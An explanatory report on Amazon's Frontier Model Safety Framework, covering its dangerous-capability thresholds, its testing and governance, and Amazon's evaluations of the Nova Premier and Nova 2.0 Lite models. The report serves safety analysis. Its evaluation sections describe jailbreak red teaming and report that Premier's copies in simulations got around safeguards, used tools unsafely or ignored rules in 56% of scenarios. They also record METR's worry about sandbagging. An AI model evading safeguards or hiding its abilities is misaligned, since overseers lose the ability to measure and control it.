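# Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework

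## From the Seoul commitments to Amazon's framework, May 2024 to February 2025

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework, a short policy on dangerous AI capabilities, in February 2025. Amazon promises not to publicly release any of its own frontier models that cross a set threshold of dangerous capability without first putting appropriate safeguards in place. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, and AI systems doing AI research in place of human researchers.

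At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Amazon agreed to publish a safety policy for its frontier models, though no law required it to. A few AI developers already had such policies at the time.

### What a frontier safety framework does

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one that September, and OpenAI followed in December. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies with published frameworks and reported that another 13 intended to publish theirs by February 2025.

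The mechanism is a conditional promise. Well before a model is ready for release, its developer writes down an ability it would consider dangerous, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. The developer then tests for that ability, usually during training and again before release. If the tests find it, the developer must respond as it chose in advance. That may mean tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model), filters on what users can get out of the model, or no release at all.

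The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's own safety body, gives two reasons to set thresholds in advance. Decisions about safety measures tend to become ad hoc without them, and protections against the gravest risks can take a long time to build. Another reason is that a company that has already paid for a model and promised it to customers is badly placed to start deciding how much danger is too much.

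A threshold can take several forms, each with weaknesses that the Forum acknowledges in its brief. Developers can limit the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but better algorithms now let smaller models do what only large ones could do before. They can also limit risk, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI has no comparable record of failures from which to estimate such a number. Most companies, including Amazon, use capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before extra protections are required. These are easier to test than a probability of disaster, though they leave out much about how people will use the model once it is on sale.

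CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The nerve agent sarin, for example, is a chemical weapon. Published frameworks focus mostly on biological threats. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), companies mostly test, with slight variations, whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

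"Uplift" means how much better people do a task with an AI model than with existing tools alone. Suppose two groups of people without biology training each have a day to plan a laboratory procedure. Both groups may search the internet, and one may also question an AI model. If the second group's plans are clearly better, the difference is the model's uplift. In the Framework, Amazon describes uplift studies as controlled trials of this kind. The baseline matters because a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found provides little or no uplift, however alarming its answers look.

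Uplift studies need human participants and take time, so developers also rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, such as a few hundred multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods. Anyone can rerun it on the next model and compare the scores. But a good score on written questions is weak evidence that the model could guide a novice through the practical work.

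In red teaming, testers attack a model to try to get dangerous help out of it. Specialists may spend days doing this by hand, or software may carry out the attacks. Amazon's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety* describes one such automated tool, from the firm PRISM Eval, which counts how many increasingly sophisticated prompts it takes before a model produces harmful content. A high count is evidence that the model's guardrails hold, but it doesn't measure what the model could do for someone who got past them, which a safety framework also needs to assess.

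### The Seoul commitments

The AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May 2024, six months after the first such summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, a press release from that day, lists Amazon among 16 companies that had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The others included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

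The text appeared the same day as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy. The text has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings, which cover managing risk, being accountable for it, and being open about it.

Most of the substance is under the first heading. Signatories undertake to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also undertake to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close a model is to breaching them. Companies should set these thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, explain how they arrived at them, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would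 pose an intolerable risk. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

Signatories must then say how they will keep risks within the limits and what they will do if a model reaches one. They may continue developing and deploying a model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. Including development makes this promise much stronger than one limited to deployment, because a model under development can be stolen or misused by insiders even if it is never deployed. Amazon's core promise, made nine months later, covered only deployment.

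On accountability, the companies agree to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work, and to keep their internal governance under review. On transparency, they agree to report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, except for details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share these details with trusted actors such as their home governments. They also agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing their models and the adequacy of their frameworks.

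In Seoul, each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. This deadline explains a small confusion in Amazon's later papers. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) refers to commitments that Amazon made at the Paris summit, but Amazon made them in Seoul.

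AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech*, a trade press report from the following week, said that Amazon had pledged to "kill development" of systems past a certain level of risk, but noted that the pledge was not legally binding. The signatories could also revise their approach as the science changed, if they publicly explained why. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in the government's press release but wrote that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

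Amazon's statement in that release was milder than the trade press version. David Zapolsky, then the company's general counsel and head of global public policy, said that Amazon was proud to endorse the commitments and agreed that companies should be transparent about how they manage the risks of frontier models, but he did not mention stopping work on a model.

### Developer, cloud host and investor

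Amazon had already described its safety practices before the Bletchley summit, in a document that AGORA's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) preserves. The document covers model evaluation, risk assessment, security and vulnerability reporting. Amazon had also joined the Frontier Model Forum alongside Meta, after Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it.

In December 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits, Amazon introduced Nova, a family of general-purpose models to succeed its Titan line. The first Nova models went on sale about two months before the Framework existed, so the Framework's pre-release tests could apply only to later ones.

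Besides developing Nova, Amazon sells access to its own models and those of other developers, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, through Bedrock, a service of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services. It is also a major investor in Anthropic. Microsoft and Google combine the same roles, but most of the companies that signed in Seoul do not. In a later report under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary disclosure scheme, Amazon described itself as "both a developer and deployer of AI".

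The Framework applies to the first of those roles. Its core promise covers frontier models "developed by Amazon", which excludes the rest of the Bedrock catalogue. A customer who uses Claude through Bedrock depends on Anthropic's policy for any comparable promise, and one who uses Llama depends on Meta's. Whether this falls short of the Seoul text is arguable. The signatories made commitments about "their" frontier models and systems, which can naturally be read as the models they build. But the same text treats deployment as a separate source of risk, and a cloud company that sells access to another firm's model has a large part in deploying it. Amazon took the narrower reading, so the Framework does not cover some of the most capable models that people use through Amazon's servers.

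### Publication in February 2025

Companies were slow to publish their frameworks. Meta announced its own on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) called Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release a "refreshing concession" from a company so committed to open models. The same month, Google DeepMind published a revised framework and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft. On 7 February OpenAI released *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), a progress report on its Bletchley and Seoul promises. The UK government added signatories to the list the same day. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to 20.

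Amazon's document dates from the same few days, but its exact publication date is uncertain because the text is undated. The best clue is the name of the file that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) links to, which ends in "2-7-final-2-9". Read as American dates, those numbers suggest a version from 7 February and a final text from 9 February. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, took 10 February as the deadline, so Amazon seems to have finished a day early. Amazon most likely published the Framework on or around the 10th, though the file name is not proof. The Framework was certainly public by March, when METR included it in its comparison.

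Amazon posted the Framework among the scientific publications on Amazon Science, its research website. A later Amazon article on the safety of Nova Premier, the largest first-generation Nova model, mentions the Framework in one sentence, which says Amazon had published it "earlier this year", consistent with its endorsement of the Seoul commitments.

Amazon met a deadline that several other signatories missed. By METR's count in March 2025, 12 companies had published a frontier safety policy. Ten were among the original 16 Seoul signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. METR did not count documents from IBM and Samsung, though it considered them similar. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed six signatories without a framework in December 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. The Midas Project applied a stricter test and found that ten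 of the original 16 had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise.

METR also gave feedback on Amazon's framework during drafting. Amazon thanks it in the opening section but does not say what METR advised or how much of the advice it took. METR had originated the idea of such policies and would later review Amazon's tests of its Nova models. Amazon's acknowledgement does not show that METR approved of the framework, and METR cautions in its index that listing a company's policy "should not be considered an endorsement" of the contents.

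## What the February 2025 text requires

The first five of the Framework's eight pages set out three thresholds, the tests for them, the protections a model needs if it crosses one, and who decides whether to release it. The last three pages describe Amazon's general security practices. The Framework does not define "frontier model", so Amazon decides which of its models have to go through the process. In its report to the OECD scheme, Amazon applies the Framework to the Nova family.

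### The three thresholds

Amazon sets one Critical Capability Threshold for each risk domain. A model crosses it only by meeting every condition in the row.

| Risk domain | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Reliably producing and deploying a weapon, through expert-level, interactive instruction | Publicly available research or tools, such as internet search |
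| Offensive cyber operations | A "moderately skilled actor" | Discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities, and automating the development and exploitation of them | Publicly available research or tools, such as internet search |
| Automated AI R&D | Nobody: the model replaces human researchers | Fully automating the research, development and deployment of frontier models that will pose severe risk | No baseline |

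To meet the CBRN threshold, a model must tutor a novice, answering questions as the work proceeds, well enough that the novice can "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Read literally, the threshold excludes a model that helps someone make a toxic agent but not disperse it. Anthropic's equivalent at the time joined the verbs with "or", so help with any one step was enough. The word "reliably" makes Amazon's threshold harder still to meet. The Frontier Model Forum points out that information alone may not get a novice past practical obstacles such as finding a laboratory and dangerous materials. A model could therefore answer every question correctly and still not enable anyone to build a weapon.

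Amazon's threshold does not cover help for experts. A model that helped a trained biologist design a pathogen worse than any known one would not cross it, whereas Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had separate levels for help to skilled people.

The cyber threshold assumes a more capable person, and Amazon gives the example of someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. To meet the threshold, a model must enable that person both to find new vulnerabilities (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) and to automate turning them into attacks. A model that only writes attack code for published flaws doesn't meet it, though such code works on any system whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Help for professional hackers doesn't count either. But a model that could do the whole job alone would presumably meet the threshold, because a moderately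 skilled person could tell it to.

Both of these thresholds depend on "material uplift", which Amazon does not quantify. Suppose that 2 in 100 novices complete a dangerous task with a search engine and 6 in 100 complete it with the model. The model triples their success rate, but 94 in 100 still fail. The Framework gives no way to tell whether that uplift is material. The Frontier Model Forum found similar wording ("significant", "meaningful" or "material") in all its members' biological thresholds, and warned that such subjective terms make it hard to compare companies.

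The baseline is also loosely defined. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic used the online resources of 2023. Amazon's baseline has no date, and internet search is the only tool it names, so it is unclear whether other companies' AI models count as "publicly available" tools. If they do, the baseline rises with every release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this danger "risk creep". Each of ten successive models could help attackers slightly more than the last, with no single increase large enough to be material, and the tenth would be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first. A fixed date creates a different problem. The tools available to attackers also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a company that keeps an old baseline may hold back a model that adds nothing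 to what attackers already have.

The threshold for automated AI R&D is the most demanding. The model must replace human researchers and fully automate research, development and deployment. A model that let ten researchers do the work of a hundred would not qualify, because human researchers would still be needed. By comparison, OpenAI's lower threshold in this domain is a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant would.

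The threshold is met only if the frontier models produced by the automated process also "pose severe risk", for instance by speeding up work on CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. This condition follows from Amazon's view that automated research is potentially valuable, and dangerous mainly because it could produce other dangerous models sooner. But the condition seems hard to test, since evaluators would have to judge models that don't exist yet. The threshold also doesn't match Amazon's stated worry about acceleration, which could become severe long before no human researchers are needed.

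### Two rounds of testing

Amazon promises to test each frontier model in two ways before deployment. A maximal capability evaluation looks for the limit of what the model can do in a risk domain. A later safeguards evaluation checks whether the model's protections are adequate.

Testers need both maximal capability evaluations and safeguards evaluations because a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, can give users access to abilities the refusals would otherwise block. Amazon took the two terms from the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which it cites. The Forum defines a maximal capability evaluation as one done after the model has learned to follow instructions but before its developer adds guardrails. Testers may use prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training) and scaffolding, which is software that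 lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. They should have a particular attacker in mind, such as a thief who has the model's weights but little computing power to retrain them. Safeguards evaluations rely mainly on prompts, and the Forum recommends repeating them when the developer changes the protections or gives the model a new tool.

Elicitation is the effort made in a test to bring out a model's full ability, and too little of it can make a dangerous model look safe. METR counts Amazon among seven companies whose policies cover elicitation, but Amazon in effect promises only to find the "outer bounds" of its models' critical capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also state that they test versions of their models that rarely refuse requests or have had no safety training. Amazon may well do the same, since the brief it cites describes that method, but the Framework does not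 require it.

Amazon tests its models with automated benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift studies. It uses public benchmarks and private test sets that it builds with experts, and its red teamers include staff, outside firms and academics. Amazon accepts that one evaluation will rarely be enough to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and says it will choose tests "as closely correlated" with the thresholds "as possible". It thus acknowledges that the tests are proxies, which is fair given the state of the science. It does not say what score or study result would count as crossing a threshold. It also does not clearly commit to an uplift study for every model, although its CBRN and cyber thresholds are both about uplift.

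Amazon says it evaluates models continually, including during training and before deployment. It will retest a deployed model before any major update that could "meaningfully enhance" its capabilities. This retesting requirement doesn't cover an unchanged model that people learn to use better through improved prompts or new scaffolding. Microsoft's policy addresses this by repeating an initial assessment at least every six months.

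### Safety Measures and Security Measures

Amazon promises to add Safety Measures and Security Measures to a model once it determines that the model has reached a threshold. Safety Measures prevent users of the released model from eliciting the dangerous capability. Security Measures protect the weights and guardrails from intruders. The model needs both because someone who stole the weights could train it to stop refusing requests.

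As examples of Safety Measures, Amazon says it tries to remove training data that could lead to unsafe behaviour, then uses worked examples and human feedback to train the model towards the behaviour it wants. It also tries to make that training hard for a malicious customer to undo by fine-tuning. Filters check prompts and answers, and staff respond to reported jailbreaks. Amazon presents all of these as current practice and does not say which it would strengthen, or by how much, for a model that had crossed a threshold.

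The security appendix is more concrete. Employees must sign in again at least once a day with a physical security token, and Amazon applies a two-person rule to every change in its code. It encrypts model data and the intermediate copies of a model that it saves during training. Its training servers run on its Nitro system, which it designed so that no human operator can access the Nitro components or the main circuit board. This claim is one of the few in the Framework for which Amazon cites independent checking, in this case outside design reviews.

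Most of these controls protect Amazon's cloud business in general. Amazon calls them a baseline and writes that it is still designing more advanced security for when models reach the thresholds. It does not say which attackers this security should withstand. The omission matters for both safety and cost, because keeping out a foreign intelligence service is much harder than keeping out a criminal gang.

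The framework requires protections to "appropriately mitigate the risks". Its one example is preventing "reliable elicitation" of the capability by malicious actors. Amazon could argue that a jailbreak that worked once in fifty attempts was unreliable, though an attacker might be willing to run a script that tries fifty times.

### Who decides

The team that runs the evaluations must report any result over a threshold to legal counsel, the Chief Security Officer and the senior vice president in charge of the model's development team. Amazon's senior leadership then reviews the plan for mitigating the risk, including how Amazon will measure whether the plan works, and must approve the mitigations before deployment. Senior leadership also reviews the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision" on release.

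This chain puts responsibility on people senior enough to stop a launch, but one of them runs the team that built the model and presumably wants it on the market. The Chief Security Officer and the lawyers may have other priorities, though Amazon gives neither a veto, and the Framework has no role for the board or an outside reviewer. The special report is also mandatory only for a result over a threshold, and other results go through the ordinary launch review. If the evaluators wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold, the Framework would not require them to take the case to the three recipients.

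Amazon also promises to publish information about a frontier model's safety and security evaluation in connection with its launch, in documents such as service cards (public descriptions of a model). The framework sets no minimum content for these documents, so a service card could comply without giving scores or disclosing that the model had crossed a threshold and needed extra protection. Amazon would not have to publish anything about a model it decided not to launch.

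Amazon committed to reviewing the Framework at least once a year and updating it "as necessary", so the first review was due by February 2026. Amazon can meet this commitment without changing the Framework, and it did not promise to announce the result of a review.

### A model that crosses the cyber threshold

Suppose Amazon is training a model and its scores on hacking benchmarks jump. The scores alone don't show that the model has reached the cyber threshold, so the evaluators test a version without guardrails and connect it to the tools a hacker would use. Red teamers find that it can locate unknown flaws in widely used software. In an uplift study, computer science graduates using the model find such flaws and automate attacks on them, while a control group with ordinary tools mostly fails. The evaluators conclude that the uplift is material and that the model has reached the threshold.

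They report this to the senior vice president, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. The development team proposes to train the model to refuse requests for attack code, add a filter for hacking prompts, and give fewer employees access to the weights. Senior leadership reviews the plan and asks how the team will know that it works. The team applies the safeguards, and the evaluators attack the model again. They find a jailbreak that often succeeds. Under the Framework, Amazon can't deploy the model yet, and the team has to find additional safeguards.

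After another round of work, the jailbreak fails almost every time. Senior leadership reads the new evaluation, judges the remaining risk acceptable and approves the launch, and Amazon publishes some information about its safety testing in the service card. A year later, Amazon plans a major update that would improve the model's coding, so it has to test again. Amazon never has to stop training the model or stop its own employees from using it in this example.

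### The text beside the Seoul wording

In the Framework, Amazon promises not to deploy a model that it can't make safe enough, but leaves out the Seoul promise to stop development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists pause commitments among the typical contents of such policies, and eight of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contain conditions for halting development. Amazon's is not among those eight, but it is among the nine that METR lists as having conditions for halting deployment.

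The meaning of "deploy" is also uncertain. The opening statement of the promise uses the word alone, which could include use inside the company. The overview narrows it to "publicly deployed", and the governance section refers to models that Amazon may not "publicly" release. The narrower reading seems more likely, but it leaves open whether a private preview for selected customers would count as public.

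The narrow reading matters most for automated AI research. A model that could replace researchers would be immediately useful inside Amazon, and the company could use it without ever offering it to a customer. The bar on public deployment would then do nothing about the risk that the threshold describes. Amazon would still have to add Security Measures, because that duty begins when it determines that a model has reached a threshold, whether or not it plans a launch. But Google DeepMind's policy, for example, also requires a review before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches its thresholds for AI research.

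The Framework only partly covers other parts of the AGORA copy of the commitments. Amazon gives a short rationale for each risk domain, but it does not explain why it set the thresholds where it did or give the specific examples of intolerable risk that the commitments call for. The commitments also call for monitoring how close a model is to a threshold, which is difficult because the Framework has one level per domain and does not define "close". Amazon does much better on securing unreleased weights and assigning responsibility to named roles.

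There are good reasons for some of this looseness. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies should avoid investing too early in safeguards against abilities that models don't yet have, and a list of required protections written in early 2025 could easily have become obsolete. A strict halt to development would also be awkward, because Amazon would need an exception for work that makes a model safe to release, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

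These arguments are strongest for the choice of safeguards. They are weaker for the thresholds, because the Seoul text specifies that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and outsiders can't do that when Amazon alone decides what "material" means. They hardly apply to internal use, where Amazon could have required the same senior leadership approval that it requires before a launch. It could also have kept its freedom to choose safeguards while promising to publish, for each model, what it counted as material uplift and why it judged the protections adequate.

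## Two Nova models tested against the thresholds, 2025 and 2026

Amazon has published full evaluations of two models under the Framework. Krishna and colleagues reported on Nova Premier in July 2025. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) covers a newer and cheaper model. Amazon concluded that both models were below all three thresholds and safe to release. Its own staff wrote both papers, but Nemesys Insights, an outside assessor, reviewed the CBRN work and METR reviewed the work on automated AI research. Amazon named no outside reviewer for the cyber tests.

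### CBRN benchmarks

Amazon began with written tests of hazardous knowledge and laboratory skill. The scores below are the fraction of questions each model got right. The baseline is Nova Pro, the best of the original Nova models from December 2024.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Recall of hazardous biology (1,273 multiple-choice questions) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
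| WMDP-Chem | Recall of hazardous chemistry (408 multiple-choice questions) | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| ProtocolQA | Choosing the fix for an error in a lab procedure (108 questions) | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding and correcting mistakes in 11 real protocols, in writing | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting difficult virology work | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

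Premier was barely better than Nova Pro at recalling facts but much better at troubleshooting procedures. The second improvement is more worrying because a novice in a laboratory is more likely to need help with a failed step than with a textbook fact. Still, Premier got more than half of the ProtocolQA questions wrong. Lite did better than Premier on chemistry and about the same on everything else, at what Amazon describes as a seventh of the cost.

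The virology scores deserve more attention than Amazon gave them. Premier and Lite both scored higher than expert virologists, who average 22.1% on this test even with internet access. The July 2025 paper did not include Premier's score, which appeared only as a comparison in the paper on Lite. Written scores are weak evidence of practical ability. But "expert-level" instruction is one of the conditions in the CBRN threshold, and on this evidence the two models may be close to meeting it in virology.

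Amazon also tested Lite on images of the structures of 105 chemicals, some dangerous and some safe. Lite's accuracy was between Nova Pro's and Premier's, and Amazon judged that Lite handled the dangerous queries more safely than Premier did.

### The Nemesys review of Premier

Nemesys chose 120 prompts as indicators of possible uplift, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. It left out any question that appeared word for word in WMDP. Three experts scored each of Premier's answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety.

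Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the remaining 78 prompts directly. The experts had tagged 44 of those 78 as prompts the model definitely should not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for safety risk, where lower is safer.

Krishna and colleagues give the false-negative rate as 61% without stating what it is a percentage of. A false negative here is an answer to a prompt that Premier should have refused. The 44 false negatives are 56% of the 78 direct answers and 37% of all 120 prompts. The 61% would fit if the experts had tagged 72 prompts for refusal, since 44 is 61% of 72, but the paper doesn't give that number.

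Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely displayed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. The capability alone would not get a novice to a working weapon. Nemesys based this on what it called a limited exploratory analysis. The analysis had no control group, so it was not an uplift study as the Framework defines one, although Amazon lists uplift studies among its methods in the paper's abstract.

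Premier gave mostly accurate answers to 44 prompts that experts thought it should have refused, a poor result for its guardrails whatever its underlying ability. The Framework required no action because the model was below the threshold, and Krishna and colleagues report no change to Premier's safeguards in response. They promised more rigorous studies for future models.

### Radiological uplift in Nova 2.0 Lite

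In the next, much larger study, Nemesys tested Lite with nearly 800 participants and concluded that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold. But Nemesys found "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain, where Lite improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for relevant topics.

Amazon deserves some credit here, since the Framework requires extra safeguards only for a model that reaches a threshold. But Amazon published very little about the study. Krishna and colleagues don't give the size of the uplift, the participants' backgrounds or the tasks the participants attempted. They also don't report whether anyone repeated the radiological tests with the new filters in place.

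The missing details matter because the verdict depends on the difference between "meaningful" uplift, which Lite provided, and "material" uplift, which would count towards the threshold. Amazon defines neither word, and the Frontier Model Forum had treated them as similar wording when it compared companies' thresholds.

The most likely explanation is that they refer to different tasks. Lite helped people plan a radiological attack, while the threshold requires enough help to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. A group with much better plans might still be unable to obtain the radioactive material or build the device, so the uplift could be large and the model still below the threshold. Alternatively, Amazon may have thought the improvement too small to be material.

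The word "overall" adds to the uncertainty. The Framework refers to "a CBRN weapon", so one type of weapon should be enough to cross the threshold. Krishna and colleagues report that Lite was below the risk threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but do not say this separately about radiological weapons. If Nemesys combined the four results into one judgement, three reassuring results could have hidden a serious one. Amazon could settle this by publishing the radiological result and the cut-off it used.

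### Cyber tests

Amazon tested both models on security knowledge and on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. In each challenge, the solver attacks a deliberately vulnerable program or analyses a file to recover a hidden string of text. Premier scored higher than Nova Pro on the knowledge tests but no higher on Cybench. Amazon counted a challenge as solved only if the model solved it in a single response, whereas a real attacker can keep trying.

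Krishna and colleagues describe six of Premier's attempts. Premier solved one simple challenge that involved unpacking a compressed program. In another, it planned a workable attack, but content filters stopped it before it wrote the final code. In the other four, it identified a sensible approach but did not finish.

Amazon attributes some of these unfinished attempts to "alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If that's right, the low scores partly reflect Premier's safety training, and its real ability may be higher. If Premier instead lacked the ability to finish, the scores are better evidence that it was below the threshold, but its safety training deserves less credit for them. The paper doesn't report a test without the safeguards, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

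Amazon's internal security teams also tried to get Premier to build malware that evades detection and to find flaws, since fixed, in old versions of open-source software. Krishna and colleagues report that Premier deflected the malicious requests or that filters blocked them when the discussion became advanced. This is useful evidence about the guardrails, but the paper gives no success rates.

Lite did 7.5% better than Nova Pro on Cybench when testers guided it through the steps. If the 7.5% is in percentage points, Lite solved three more of the 40 challenges. Most of the improvement was on the easy challenges. Lite often analysed a vulnerability correctly but rarely turned its analysis into a working attack on the harder challenges.

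Amazon then tested Lite on Hack The Box, a commercial platform that provides computer networks for people to practise attacking. Amazon chose private challenges so that Lite could not have seen the solutions. The testers first let Lite work alone, then gave it more context where it had failed. Finally, they had people work with it, which was the stage closest to the Framework's cyber threshold.

Amazon reports a "marginal improvement (within 10% of human baseline)" in cloud security testing, across measures of task complexity, efficiency and time. This probably means that people did up to 10% better with Lite than without it, but it could also mean that Lite came within 10% of human performance, which would be much more impressive. Krishna and colleagues don't give the number of testers or their results on individual tasks. They also describe the threshold at one point as help for a "non-expert",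 although the Framework refers to a moderately skilled actor and their final conclusion uses the Framework's wording. A model could help a computer science graduate a great deal and still be useless to a novice, so the wording could affect whether a model is judged to cross the threshold.

### Automated AI research

RE-Bench gives a model limited computing resources and an engineering problem of the kind AI researchers face. Amazon describes three such problems in each paper. The models had to repair a damaged language model, make a training program run faster without changing its results, and build a language model from a small set of permitted operations.

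Both models could plan and correct some of their own mistakes, but they struggled to produce good final results. Premier worked out much of the damaged model's structure but submitted a version that crashed. On the restricted language model, it got its code running, but the result was no better than the starting model. Lite found a valid way to speed up the training program through trial and error. On the restricted model, it kept trying new designs but overlooked the need to train them.

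METR reviewed Premier's full transcripts from six RE-Bench tasks and rescored its submissions by hand. It found that each submission either failed to work or performed materially worse than the reference solution. METR judged that Premier had not crossed the threshold and that better prompts or modest further training would be unlikely to change this. It still advised periodic retesting.

Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of Premier worked together or competed on a research goal. An AI red-teaming agent generated the scenarios, and other AI models judged whether the copies used tools unsafely, got around safeguards or ignored the rules. The judges flagged such behaviour in 56% of Premier's scenarios, against 33% for Nova Pro. The rates for individual copies were 32.2% for Premier and 17.4% for Nova Pro.

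Krishna and colleagues suggest that Premier had more opportunities to do something the judges would flag because it was capable of more complex interactions. They reviewed the flagged behaviour and found that none of it crossed a threshold. That is plausible, but the simulations were a poor test of the threshold for automated AI research, because how often a model breaks rules doesn't show whether it could replace a researcher. The rise in flagged behaviour is a concern in its own right, and the Framework has no threshold for it. Krishna and colleagues give no comparable figures for Lite, so it is unclear whether the problem got better or worse.

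Amazon quoted METR's conclusion on Lite directly. METR again found the model below the threshold, relying mainly on RE-Bench transcripts and benchmark scores that Amazon had supplied. METR also received information about how long Amazon might have used Lite internally before releasing it, a period that the Framework's bar on public deployment doesn't cover. Amazon did not publish the length of that period.

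These reviews subjected Amazon's conclusions to some outside scrutiny, but METR depended on Amazon for the test results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a similar use of company information, in which OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence in its own tests of GPT-5. METR (2026) also used non-public material in its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but still found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and published that criticism itself.

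### Active filters and elicitation

Amazon promised in the Framework to run separate maximal capability and safeguards evaluations, but its two papers instead divide the tests into automated benchmarks and "human-centric" evaluations. The papers often treat a refusal as evidence that the model is below a threshold.

Some of Premier's tests clearly measured the model with its safeguards on. Filters interrupted a Cybench challenge, and Premier refused or deflected about a third of the Nemesys prompts. METR noted that filters were also active in the research scenarios it reviewed, and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off to rule out "sandbagging", in which a model appears less capable than it is. On RE-Bench, METR saw no sign that refusals were hiding Premier's abilities.

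Less information is available about the setup for Lite. Amazon gave METR information to help rule out severe under-elicitation, and METR said this made it more confident that the results did not severely underestimate the risk from automated AI research. METR's statement doesn't cover the CBRN or cyber tests. In the CBRN study, Krishna and colleagues attribute the low results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to Amazon's "existing safety systems", which suggests that participants used the protected version.

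Testing a model with its safeguards on is a reasonable way to estimate the risk from ordinary customers, but not from someone who steals the weights or a user with an effective jailbreak. If filters keep a dangerous model's scores low, Amazon may also conclude that the model is below the threshold and never apply the extra Security Measures meant to protect its weights.

Premier and Lite were probably below the threshold for automated AI research under any test conditions. Amazon (2025) reported that Premier fixed 42.4% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, compared with 62.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and neither model was close to replacing a research team. The cyber verdicts also seem likely to be right, though there is less evidence for them. The CBRN verdicts are the least certain, because the models did well on the written tests and the human studies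 are the hardest to check.

### Amazon's disclosures at launch

Amazon had promised to publish safety information at launch, and for Premier it did so in a technical report dated 30 April 2025. The report named the benchmarks and outside assessors and stated that Premier was below the threshold in each domain, but gave no scores from these tests. The scores were not published until July.

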